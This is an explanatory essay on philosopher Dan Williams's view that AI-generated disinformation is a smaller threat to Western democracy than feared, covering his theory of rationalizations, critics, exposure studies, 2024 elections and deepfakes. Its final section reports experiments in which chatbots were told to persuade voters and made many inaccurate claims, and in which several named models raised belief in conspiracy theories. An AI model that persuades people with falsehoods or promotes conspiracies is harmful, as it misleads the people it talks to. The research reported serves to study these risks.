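# Dan Williams on AI-generated disinformation: his argument that the threat to democracy is overstated, and his critics

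## What does Dan Williams argue about AI-generated disinformation?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. Since they came into wide public use in late 2022, many journalists, officials and researchers have feared that propagandists will use them to damage democracy by producing convincing false content faster than anyone can check it. Researchers commonly use "misinformation" for any false or misleading content, whatever the spreader's intent, and "disinformation" for misinformation that people spread knowing it is false or misleading.

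Dan Williams thinks most commentators greatly overstate the danger of AI-generated disinformation, at least for Western democracies. He is an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of Sussex and an associate fellow of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He writes about the subject in academic papers and in his Substack newsletter, Conspicuous Cognition, and in May 2026 he lectured on misinformation in the Network Science Institute's *The Focus on Misinformation in Science and Society*.

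### The alarm

More than 27,000 people signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. They called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They raised the danger of disinformation first, asking, "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?"

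The following January the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meeting, published a survey of over 1,400 experts, policy-makers and business leaders. In its *Global Risks 2024* (2024), misinformation and disinformation ranked first among the risks of the next two years, ahead of war and economic trouble. The Forum tied the result to generative AI in a companion article, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), which mentions cloned voices, counterfeit websites and deepfakes (realistic but fake video, audio or images made with AI) at a time when almost three billion people were due to vote. Other harms from AI ranked only 29th, so the respondents' short-term worries about AI were mostly about disinformation. Misinformation and disinformation ranked first again a year later, Thomas (2025) reported for Euronews.

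Williams objects that nobody can assess such a ranking without knowing what "misinformation" means. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, he considered two definitions. If it means outright fabrication, such as an invented story on a website posing as a news outlet, he argues that it is rare, that its audience is mostly a small and already committed fringe, and that ranking it above nuclear war makes no sense. If it means any communication that misleads, he argues that it includes nearly every human mistake, so the experts have named human fallibility as the top risk of the next two years. He does think fabrications can cause harm, and said they played a part in the 2024 riots in Britain. His choice between two definitions is a little too simple, though, because much of what his own theory describes, true facts arranged to mislead, falls somewhere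 between them.

In *AI-based disinformation is probably not a major threat to democracy*, Williams (2024) describes four kinds of fear specific to AI. Deepfakes might trick people or lead them to distrust every recording. Propagandists might use AI to write hyper-persuasive arguments for falsehoods, such as the claim that an election was stolen. Bots might replace the human staff of troll farms. Campaigns might use micro-targeting to tailor their messages to each recipient.

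### A theory of demand

Williams had a theory of misinformation before he was asked about chatbots. It starts from a puzzle he described in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding* (Williams, 2022), a post on a London School of Economics blog. False claims make up a small share of what most people read and watch, and people are not especially easy to fool, yet many of them are badly wrong about the world.

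Williams's claim that people are hard to fool is contested. He relies on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, whose book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) collects the evidence against human gullibility. Mercier, Dan Sperber and others use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental habits by which people check what they hear against their own beliefs and their trust in the source. The evolutionary argument is that deception has always been dangerous, so credulous ancestors would have lost out to suspicious ones. Williams told Hear This Idea that people by default reject claims that don't fit what they already think. A speaker can overcome that default with a good argument or by giving the listener reason to trust them. That trust depends on the situation; Williams considers his mother extraordinarily trustworthy, but he would not believe her in a poker game. He thinks people err more often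 by ignoring reliable sources than by believing unreliable ones.

People are vigilant when they want accurate beliefs. A large exception is when they want a particular conclusion, for example because their group favours it, and let their guard down for anything that supports it. In Nautilus' *What Is Misinformation Doing to Us?* (2022), Williams described this as almost a "strategic gullibility".

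Williams had worked out the exception earlier that year in an academic paper, *The marketplace of rationalizations* (Williams, 2022), in which he argued that people want some beliefs for reasons other than truth. Some beliefs are comforting, while others flatter the believer's group or show loyalty to it. But people can't believe at will. Even a bribe couldn't make someone believe on the spot that the moon is made of cheese. To settle on a belief they want, people need reasons that look like evidence for it, which Williams calls the rationalization constraint. He uses "rationalization" to mean information that someone creates or selects to support a belief people want to hold for other reasons.

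An addict who wants to deny the addiction has to come up with justifications alone. When millions of people want to believe the same thing, they can rely on specialists for justifications, much as most people rely on farmers for food. Pundits and media companies compete to supply these justifications, and Williams calls this competition the marketplace of rationalizations.

In politics, the buyers want support for their side. Frimer, Skitka and Motyl found in 2017 that partisans will pay to avoid the other side's arguments, which would be odd if they were trying to find out the truth. Republican voters largely went along when their party changed course on trade and foreign policy under Donald Trump, while right-wing media kept supplying reasons to fear the Democrats. Williams infers that the belief in need of support was that Republicans deserved power, and that the policies were negotiable.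 He also cites a 2020 study by Nyhan and colleagues, in which partisans who accepted a fact-checker's correction of a claim that favoured their party did not support the party any less afterwards.

Sellers earn money from subscriptions and advertising, but many people who post about politics make no money from it and instead gain attention and prestige, which they can measure in followers and likes.

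Information is hard to sell, however. Reading an argument does not use it up, sellers struggle to keep out people who have not paid, and buyers cannot judge the quality until they have consumed it. Buyers therefore look for a source that has served them well before, so a successful seller is mainly selling a reputation. This is the most important step in the theory for the question of AI. Starting a blog or a YouTube channel cost almost nothing long before ChatGPT, but newcomers lacked an audience that trusted them, and a text generator does not supply one.

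AI could still matter under the theory in another way. Williams also wrote that good rationalizations are hard to produce, and he compared the skill to a defence lawyer's. A language model that could argue like a good lawyer very cheaply would make good rationalizations less scarce, regardless of its effect on anyone's reputation.

The comparison with lawyers also explains why rationalizations seldom consist of lies. A claim that readers know to be false cannot justify anything, and a skilled advocate can build a persuasive case from true claims. Puglisi and Snyder found in 2011 that American newspapers with Democratic readers gave more space to Republican scandals, and newspapers with Republican readers gave more to Democratic ones. Such selective coverage can mislead readers even if the scandals are real.

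Williams has good evidence that readers influence a newspaper's slant more than owners do. Gentzkow and Shapiro found in 2010 that a newspaper's slant follows the politics of its readers, and that two newspapers with the same owner are no more alike in slant than two chosen at random. For television, he cites Fox News, which catered to conservatives and enlarged its regular audience by about half between 2000 and 2004, and MSNBC, which turned to liberal viewers in 2006. He grants that media and audiences probably influence each other, since partisan media can deepen the divisions they depend on, and he calls his whole paper speculative.

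In a December 2023 essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Williams used the theory to criticize the habit of describing misinformation as a disease. The best-known label for this idea is the World Health Organization's word "infodemic". He argued that false content is often a symptom, because people who distrust institutions, or who treat politics as a struggle between sects, go looking for it. Some of them have reason for their distrust, he wrote, such as officials who tell "noble lies" to manage the public, or their own exclusion from power. He therefore expected little from censorship and debunking, and thought they might make the distrust worse.

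Altay and Mercier (2026) have since defended a similar view in *Misinformation is a symptom*. They accept that misinformation shapes the specific false beliefs people hold, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism, but argue that it doesn't follow that misinformation causes people to refuse vaccines. Still, a symptom can also do harm. Williams told Hear This Idea that a steady supply of one-sided content can entrench people in their views and radicalise some of them.

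### The February 2024 essay

Williams applied all this to AI in a newsletter essay, which he reposted on 25 February 2024 to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. He argues from four premises.

Williams first denies that online disinformation is the root of the West's political troubles. Since 2016, commentators have blamed it for right-wing populism, falling trust in institutions and the rejection of public health advice. He replies that there is no systematic evidence that false beliefs are more common than they used to be, that average exposure is low, and that the few heavy consumers of such material already had extreme or conspiratorial outlooks. Demagogues and conspiracy theories are also far older than the internet. He doesn't think voters who never saw a lie online would adopt the opinions of well-educated liberal professionals, because ignorance,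 intuition and lazy reasoning produce plenty of error on their own. He concedes that a mistaken panic about social media would not prove the panic about AI mistaken, but it would remove the usual premise that AI will add to something already known to be ruining democracies.

Then comes the difficulty of persuasion, for which he gives five reasons.

- People tend to reject information that conflicts with what they already believe. This is partly rational, though they overdo it.
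- They accept claims from sources they trust, and trust is slow to earn and easy to lose.
- Outside the laboratory they choose what to read and watch, and mostly choose what suits them. Participants in an experiment see whatever message the researchers give them.
- Changes of mind tend to fade.
- A person who does change one belief rarely goes on to change worldview, party or vote.

To illustrate how persuasion fades, Williams uses a false report that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump for president. Suppose a reader trusts Bob, who posts the story. The reader believes it, and a researcher measuring persuasion at that moment would conclude that the story had worked. But the reader then sees that the BBC hasn't reported it, although a papal endorsement would be news everywhere. The reader gives up the belief and stops trusting Bob, so Bob's next false story is less likely to persuade the reader.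 Anyone who tries to deceive the same people repeatedly loses their trust in the same way.

The example assumes that the reader trusts the BBC more than Bob. A reader who thinks the BBC is part of the conspiracy will keep the belief and continue to trust Bob. On Williams's account, though, that reader already distrusted mainstream sources before Bob posted anything.

Williams also describes a woman who was worried about AI and elections until he asked whether she expected AI disinformation to dupe her into voting Conservative, a party she hated. She took his point. The anecdote is weak evidence, because committed opponents are among the voters least likely to switch, and other people decide close elections. Williams raises this problem himself. He also considers that AI might prove unusually persuasive, or might do harm without changing any votes, by convincing more Republicans that their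 opponents stole the 2020 election. He answers "Maybe" and relies on his remaining premises.

The first of these is about competition. Western media compete for limited attention, and audiences choose among them. Most of what people post reaches almost nobody. Williams notes that the median YouTube video has forty views and no likes or comments. A propagandist with no following therefore gains little from producing more fakes. He has to draw people away from outlets such as the BBC and the New York Times, which have spent decades building a reputation and benefit from exposing him. Williams thinks the threat of exposure keeps much of the press honest about narrow matters of fact, though not necessarily about what it selects and how it frames it. The threat doesn't constrain sources that serve people who distrust the mainstream, because their readers discount the debunking. But that audience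 already has plenty of material made for it, and Williams sees little reason to expect AI to make it bigger.

The last premise is that governments, mainstream media and large companies will have more powerful AI than their challengers, and so can outdo them at both persuasion and detection.

One way to combine Williams's premises is to treat the harm from a piece of AI disinformation as the product of four factors: how many people see it who do not already agree with it, what share of them believe it, how long they believe it, and how often it changes what they do. Competition and people's choice of sources limit how many see it. Vigilance limits the share who believe it, later correction shortens the belief, and settled political loyalties keep it from affecting votes. Cheaper content matters only if it finds new readers, which is why automated troll farms trouble Williams so little. Hyper-persuasive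 arguments and micro-targeting are different because they would directly affect the share who believe, and only experiments on AI persuasion can show by how much.

This reasoning does not address part of the fear about deepfakes, which is that they will lead people to distrust all recordings. That could happen even if people are hard to persuade, because no one would need to believe any particular falsehood. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, who mostly agreed with Williams, made a related argument, to which he did not reply. The reader argued that disinformation was never meant to change minds, only to reduce trust in anonymous exchanges online, which makes it harder for people to organise there.

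Williams limits his conclusion to Western democracies. The research he relies on comes mainly from the United States, Britain and Northern and Western Europe, and he told Nautilus that there was much less of it elsewhere. In a country without a widely trusted broadcaster, the correction in the story about the Pope might never arrive. He also wrote about the AI of the time, GPT-4, and left aside superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His reasons for thinking persuasion is hard are based on human persuaders and campaigns, so they apply only while AI persuades people in roughly the ways other people do.

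### Objections from readers

One reader on the forum found the arguments decent but "handwavy", since each pointed towards less worry but none showed how much less. Williams called this a fair point. He said he had written the piece as a hobby and objected to a double standard, in which alarmed commentary on AI disinformation cites even less research but rarely faces the same demand. That complaint seems right, but the size of the effect is still unmeasured, so doubting the alarm doesn't yet justify confidence that the effect is small.

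The same reader doubted that reputation counts for much on social media, arguing that people who say they saw something on Facebook have not usually considered the source. The reader also estimated that people get news from social media about two-thirds as much as from news websites and apps. Williams replied that most of us greatly overestimate how much others get their information from social media, and referred the reader to an earlier post. The estimate is weak evidence on its own, because a BBC report read on Facebook also counts as news from social media. But the objection has some force against the premise about competition, because a friend who shares a fabrication lends it credibility even if the fabricator has no reputation.

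Another commenter questioned the measurements behind the claim that exposure is low. Many studies count links to websites on a list of poor sources, so they miss falsehoods in users' own words, images and videos. Many also cover only Twitter. The commenter added that repetition makes a statement seem truer, so a large volume of falsehoods might affect even vigilant people, though probably only slightly. Williams did not reply to either point.

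He did accept one reader's summary of his view, that democracy already uses information so badly that misinformation cannot make it much worse. He wrote that democracy was already "a kind of epistemological disaster" and that estimates of what AI adds should take that into account. Another commenter objected that even a bad system can be in balance, and that a modest disturbance could have large effects because people have had more practice at discounting the familiar bias of traditional media than at spotting newer kinds of misinformation. The commenter added that even if misinformation makes things only 5% worse, it may deserve attention because it is easier to fix than ignorance, poor education or apathy.

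Williams answered neither argument. To answer the one about easy fixes, he could have drawn on his essay from two months earlier to argue that, if false content is a symptom of distrust, suppressing it may not be easy and may deepen the distrust. The argument about balance is harder for him to answer, because his premises describe how people and media behaved before generative AI, and the commenter worries that this behavior will change.

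## Do exposure data and recent elections support him?

Williams claims that most people see little misinformation, and researchers measure this exposure in two ways. Some count how often items that professional fact-checkers have rated false appear in people's feeds. Others rate whole outlets for reliability, sometimes thousands of them, and count everything from an unreliable outlet as misinformation. The misinformation researcher Sacha Altay said on Williams's Conspicuous Cognition Podcast in January 2026 that both methods give roughly the same answer, about 1 to 5% of the news people come across. The share seems to be higher in the United States and France than in Britain or Germany.

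### What the exposure figures cover

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) collects many of these estimates. Untrustworthy sites made up 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election, and between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. When television is included, fake news sites make up 0.1% of the media Americans consume. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

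Budak and colleagues blame part of that gap on large numbers reported without a denominator. Facebook disclosed that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, and newspapers widely repeated the figure. Those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Exposure is also uneven. Around that election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites, so a typical user saw even less than the average suggests.

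These methods can overestimate or underestimate exposure to misinformation. Studies that use a list of unreliable outlets count those outlets' accurate articles as misinformation, but miss false articles in reliable outlets and in unlisted unreliable ones. Most of the studies also record visits to websites and lack data on what people see inside social media apps, especially on phones. They provide little evidence about images, as a commenter on Williams's essay pointed out, or about voice messages and private chats.

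Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at Cambridge and probably the best-known defender of the alarm, thinks these gaps hide a lot of misinformation. In Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), a podcast debate with Hugo Mercier, he estimated that misleading health content makes up perhaps 20 to 30% of what people see in their feeds, and that manipulated political images make up as much as 25% of the images they see on Facebook. Yang, Davis and Hindman published a figure close to the second one in 2023, but they found misinformation in 23% of a sample of *political* images that pages and public groups had *posted*. What people post can differ a good deal from what they see. Budak and colleagues cite a study in which fake news sites received 7% of clicks on links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

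Van der Linden also suspects that platforms withhold their data because it would embarrass them. He may be right, but companies have other reasons for secrecy, and we can't estimate the share from his suspicion. Altay expects the share to stay about the same if researchers include images, because they would also have to add all the harmless images to the total. He admits that nobody has settled this. He also described research that recorded what was on people's phone screens every couple of seconds and found that during the last US presidential campaign they saw content about Donald Trump for less than three seconds a day on average.

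### The dispute in *Nature*

Budak and colleagues published their review in *Nature* in June 2024. In the same issue, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky, van der Linden and others argued, in words quoted by Scientific American, that online misinformation was an even "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Ecker, Tay and colleagues developed the case in December 2024 in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, arguing that misinformation is not negligible under "reasonably inclusive definitions" and that it changes important beliefs and behaviour.

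The two sides disagree less about the data than this suggests. Van der Linden accepts that few people see outright fabrications, and Mercier uses the same 1 to 5% estimate for fake news. They disagree over whether to count misleading material that contains some truth. Williams answers with the dilemma he posed about the World Economic Forum's ranking, and adds that the broad definition makes the term useless for analysis. His podcast co-host, Henry Shevlin, pressed him on an intermediate case, an outlet that reports only real vaccine deaths but does so often enough that readers come to think they are common. Williams asked who would decide which outlets are guilty of this. He said that heavy coverage of American police killing unarmed black people may also lead the public to overestimate how often it happens, and that he does not want researchers to rule on such cases as if they were technical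 questions.

This is a good reason for researchers to be careful with the label, but it doesn't show that the material is harmless. The material's effects can be measured whatever it is called. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Allen, Watts and Rand used experiments to estimate how much different stories about Covid vaccines lowered people's willingness to be vaccinated, and combined the results with the number of times American Facebook users had viewed each story. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were persuasive, but few people saw them. Unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines, many of them from mainstream outlets, reduced willingness to be vaccinated by an estimated 46 times as much overall. One of the most viewed was an accurate *Chicago Tribune* report of a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination.

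Altay objects to calling such headlines misinformation, arguing that newspapers should be free to report possible side effects. He is probably right about the word, but on vaccines, at least, the low exposure figures cover the part of the problem that did the least harm. Williams can accept this more easily than most, since he argues that effective propaganda relies on selected truths. Still, it weakens any inference that people are not being misled, if that inference rests on how few fabrications they see.

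The other half of the dispute is about cause and effect. Mercier told Undark that American vaccination against measles, mumps and rubella dipped slightly after Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the vaccine to autism, when some doctors believed the paper and the media mostly ignored it. Vaccination did not fall later, he said, when coverage was heavy. He infers that people take little notice of the media on such matters. The British case counts against this, because the press there covered Wakefield intensively and uptake in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. But Wakefield had published in *The Lancet*, so the British case shows the effect a falsehood can have when it has the backing of a respected journal and national newspapers, which an anonymous fabricator lacks.

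### Can people be inoculated?

The definition also affects how to counter misinformation. Van der Linden's remedy is "inoculation", which Williams attacked when he reviewed van der Linden's book *Foolproof* for the Boston Review. The idea goes back to the psychologist William McGuire, who proposed after the Korean War that a weak dose of propaganda could protect people against brainwashing. In van der Linden's game *Bad News*, players pose as a fake-news tycoon and practise six techniques: discrediting critics, stirring emotion, polarizing, impersonating, alleging conspiracies and trolling. Using the techniques is supposed to help players recognize them elsewhere.

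Williams replies that honest people use most of these techniques too. Martin Luther King's speeches were highly emotional, and people who accused senior Catholic clergy of conspiring to hide child abuse were right. Whether a claim is true depends on the facts, so readers often can't judge it by how it is presented.

He also thinks the experiments overstate how well the game works. Suppose five of ten headlines are false, and a player calls all ten true before the game and all ten false afterward. The player now catches every false headline but is no better at telling true from false. Williams cites a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggesting that the games mostly produce this general suspicion. Van der Linden had tried to rule this out in one study by including two accurate headlines, but they concerned Trump's plan for a border wall and the date of Brexit, which participants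 in 2019 already knew about.

Some newer evidence supports the other side. In October 2025 van der Linden announced a meta-analysis in which such training improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news "without causing undue skepticism". Style is also a better guide to reliability than Williams allows. Carrasco-Farré found in 2022 that misinformation was ten times more likely than reliable content to rely on negative emotional appeals, and Lebernegg and colleagues reported in 2024 that software using such cues could sort true from false items with over 83% accuracy.

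A sign can be useful without being infallible, so this answers part of the objection. How useful it is depends on how common misinformation is. If 3% of 1,000 news stories are false, a reader who judges both true and false stories with 83% accuracy will catch about 25 of the 30 false ones and wrongly suspect about 165 true ones, so about seven in eight of the reader's suspicions will be mistaken. If a quarter of the stories were false, most of the suspicions would be correct. Williams's case against inoculation is therefore strong if exposure is as low as he thinks, but much weaker if van der Linden's figures are right.

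### What happened in the elections

In October 2023, before the large round of elections the following year, Felix Simon, Altay and Mercier extended the argument about exposure to cover AI in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They thought AI might make misinformation more plentiful, convincing and personalized, but expected each change to have little effect. They reasoned about quantity much as Williams did. On the podcast, Altay addressed quality, saying that "cheapfakes", such as a real photograph with a false date or place, are more popular than deepfakes because anyone can make them.

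Shevlin offered Amelia as a counterexample. She is a purple-haired anti-immigration activist in a British game meant to discourage radicalization. In January 2026, people on the anti-immigration right adopted her as a heroine and posted many AI-generated pictures and videos of her on social media. Shevlin thought the joke would have faded sooner if they had needed to make everything by hand. Altay replied that memes have always been easy to make. Even if Shevlin is right, Amelia's audience already existed, though AI may have given it more material to rally around.

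*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that the predicted effects had not happened in 2024 and that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI. Politicians in several countries used AI to make themselves look strong and their opponents look weak or stupid. Indian campaigns used it to translate their material into the country's many languages. Altay told the podcast that this work was not a systematic review and was "not super reliable". The Alan Turing Institute also found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

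In December 2024, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no deceptive intent in half of the cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. For the deceptive half, they judged that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI.

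One of the best-known fakes of the year fits that judgement. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received an automated call in which a copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting, a message that a good impressionist could have recorded. But the database contains only cases that people noticed, and counting fakes does not measure their effect. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes the alarm before the 2024 US election as premature and based on very little evidence, but there is little evidence for reassurance either.

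The evidence from 2024 is also getting old. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agreed that AI had caused no catastrophe that year but warned against mistaking that for stability. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin circulated in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw. She won with about 63% of the vote. Her landslide is a poor test of the fake's effect, because losing several points would not have changed the outcome. Counts from 2024 also cannot show what AI did in the US midterms of November 2026, when campaigns had far better tools.

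### Small groups

Averages are the wrong measure for some harms. Van der Linden argues that a propagandist need not convince a whole population, because a vulnerable subgroup can decide a close election. The exposure data weaken this concern somewhat. In 2016 the fifth of Americans with the most conservative information diets made 62% of the visits to untrustworthy sites, and few of them were likely to be undecided between the parties. But a call that tells people not to vote can work without changing anyone's politics.

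The same concentration is dangerous when the risk is violence, because people who are already hostile need only a target. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, people online gave him an invented name and described him as a Muslim asylum seeker. He had been born in Cardiff. Rioters attacked a mosque in the town the next day, and riots followed elsewhere in England. Williams concedes that fabrications played a part, but he can fairly say that the hostility came first and that the lie needed no AI. However, Altay and Mercier concede that misinformation shapes specific false beliefs, and this matters more here because a mob's specific beliefs determine whom it attacks.

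In India in 2018, false rumours on WhatsApp about child kidnappers led to at least 16 lynchings, which killed 29 people. Studies of web traffic would have missed these rumours.

Williams himself has described how a fringe can gain influence without growing. He said on the podcast that belief in conspiracy theories does not seem to have become more common, but that social media lets believers find each other and coordinate. A fake could help them do this even if it converted nobody. Budak and colleagues want platforms held accountable for exposing the heaviest consumers of false and extreme content to it, because the risk of real-world harm is greatest among them. If these consumers make up one per cent of American adults, they number more than two and a half million.

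The same question arises about the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Mercier told Undark that the rioters already had strong beliefs about Trump and sought out media that confirmed them. When the host asked whether earlier misinformation had helped form those beliefs, he allowed it a role "at the margin". But Arceneaux and Truex reported in 2022 that nearly 75% of Republicans regarded the 2020 result as legitimate on election day, and only about 40% did within a few days, as Trump stepped up his claims of fraud. Losing the election would have created a demand for such claims anyway, so the timing doesn't show how much of the drop Trump caused. Trump also had a huge audience that trusted him, which Williams says propagandists usually lack.

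### Trust in real recordings

Deepfakes could also do harm by making people doubt genuine recordings. The "liar's dividend" is the advantage a guilty person gains when real evidence can be dismissed as fake. Something close to this happened in August 2024, when Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was an AI fake. The claim was easy to refute because thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own photographs (Atlantic Council, 2024). A similar claim about a secret recording of two people in a room would be harder to refute, because no one else would have witnessed the conversation.

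Altay expects people to cope with fake videos. Text has always been easy to fake, and photographers have manipulated pictures since photography began, but people managed by relying on reputation and punishing those who deceived them. If viewers see a stranger's video of President Macron declaring war, Altay expects them to check the established media, as in Williams's story about the Pope. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote had defended a similar position in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), arguing that recordings were trustworthy largely because of social norms about making and using them.

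Shevlin doubted that the norms would hold. He noted that file sharing had made music piracy normal for a generation, and that the White House had recently posted a manipulated picture of a protester. Altay predicted that people would become less forgiving of such behaviour, but admitted that this was an optimistic guess.

His comparison with text also overlooks how recordings differ from it. The philosopher Regina Rini argued in 2020 that recordings act as a "backstop" for testimony, because they can settle disputes between people who do not trust each other and because speakers are more careful with the truth when they know a recording might contradict them. If a video's credibility depends entirely on its publisher's reputation, people who distrust the BBC can dismiss its footage as easily as its reporting. Altay accepts a version of this problem, since he expects it to become harder to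 trust sources without a track record, which would include a bystander who films a police beating.

The best experimental evidence on the liar's dividend comes from Schiff, Schiff and Bueno in the *American Political Science Review*. In five survey experiments with over 15,000 Americans, they presented real political scandals in text or video and varied the politician's response. When participants had read about the scandal, falsely calling the story misinformation won back some support and worked better than apologizing or staying silent. It mostly failed when they had watched a video. Politicians could therefore already benefit from falsely dismissing written reports as fake, even without deepfakes. The video result is reassuring but dated, because the experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when few viewers had reason to think that anyone could fake such footage convincingly.

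## Can AI systems persuade people better than he expected?

In a late 2024 interview with Hear This Idea, Williams predicted that AI persuasion would hit a ceiling fairly quickly. He thinks most supposed tricks of persuasion don't work, so greater intelligence would help only up to a point, because a persuader still has to find good evidence and arguments for the conclusion. His prediction was about a single argument at a single moment. He said AI might outdo people over a longer period, but he had no confident view about that.

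He relied partly on a preprint by Ben Tappin and colleagues, almost certainly *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). Tappin, Kobi Hackenburg and others used 24 language models of different sizes to write 720 messages about American political issues, and tested the messages on about 26,000 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. But the participants only read a message, and couldn't object or ask questions as people can with a chatbot.

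### Facts in bulk

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested conversations instead. Their three experiments, published in *Science*, involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interaction, but Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample.

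Their results on model size support Williams's argument. A model trained with ten times as much computing power moved people about 1.6 points further, so each further gain of that size takes another tenfold increase. Later training made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best. Using it raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. This counts against Williams's premise that governments and large companies will out-persuade their challengers because they have more powerful AI.

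The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, so micro-targeting, one of the four fears Williams described in 2024, seems to matter little.

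These results are close to what Williams expected, except that the models' claims did not have to be true. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to argue with facts. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move people by about 16 points, or 26 if they disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. David Rand, a co-author, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a bot required to keep supplying facts eventually runs out of good ones. Lying did not help in itself, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. But if people respond to whatever looks like evidence, a shortage of good evidence limits AI persuasion less than Williams supposed.

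### Voters in three countries

In a *Nature* paper of December 2025, Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before real elections. About two months before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

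Here too, the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

The small American effect fits Williams's view that people resist what conflicts with their existing beliefs, because few Americans were still forming an opinion of Trump by 2024. When the same team tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. Chatbots may therefore have the most influence in referendums and minor contests, where voters know less and fewer journalists check claims.

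Rand calls the American effect "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than that of campaign advertisements, according to Scientific American. That comparison relies on earlier studies of advertising. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chatbots and advertisements directly by randomly assigning people to a chatbot or a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. It found no evidence across three policy issues that the chatbot was more persuasive.

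### Conspiracy theories

AI can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, even though believers have a reputation for being beyond argument. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Waldron mentions a later study in which the arguments also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not depend on special trust in machines.

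Williams found this promising when he discussed it on the podcast Hear This Idea, partly because a chatbot can patiently present arguments that people find unpleasant to make to each other. He also guessed that AI would be about as good at promoting bad beliefs as good ones.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) largely confirmed that guess. In four experiments, nearly 4,000 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued for or against it. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger.

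This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of epistemic vigilance, though the researchers had chosen undecided people, who had no firm belief to defend. Corrections also worked well. In a second conversation, participants learned that the chatbot had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted, and their belief fell below its starting level. Williams's story about the Pope's endorsement follows the same pattern. However, everyone in the experiment received the correction immediately, whereas a propagandist's audience may never see one.

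The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing in favour. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to, and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. The 4.6-point rise shows that true claims can mislead, as Williams has long said of partisan media.

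Newer models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracies by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote them and lowered belief by 14 points. The danger from mainstream chatbots therefore depends a good deal on what their developers allow.

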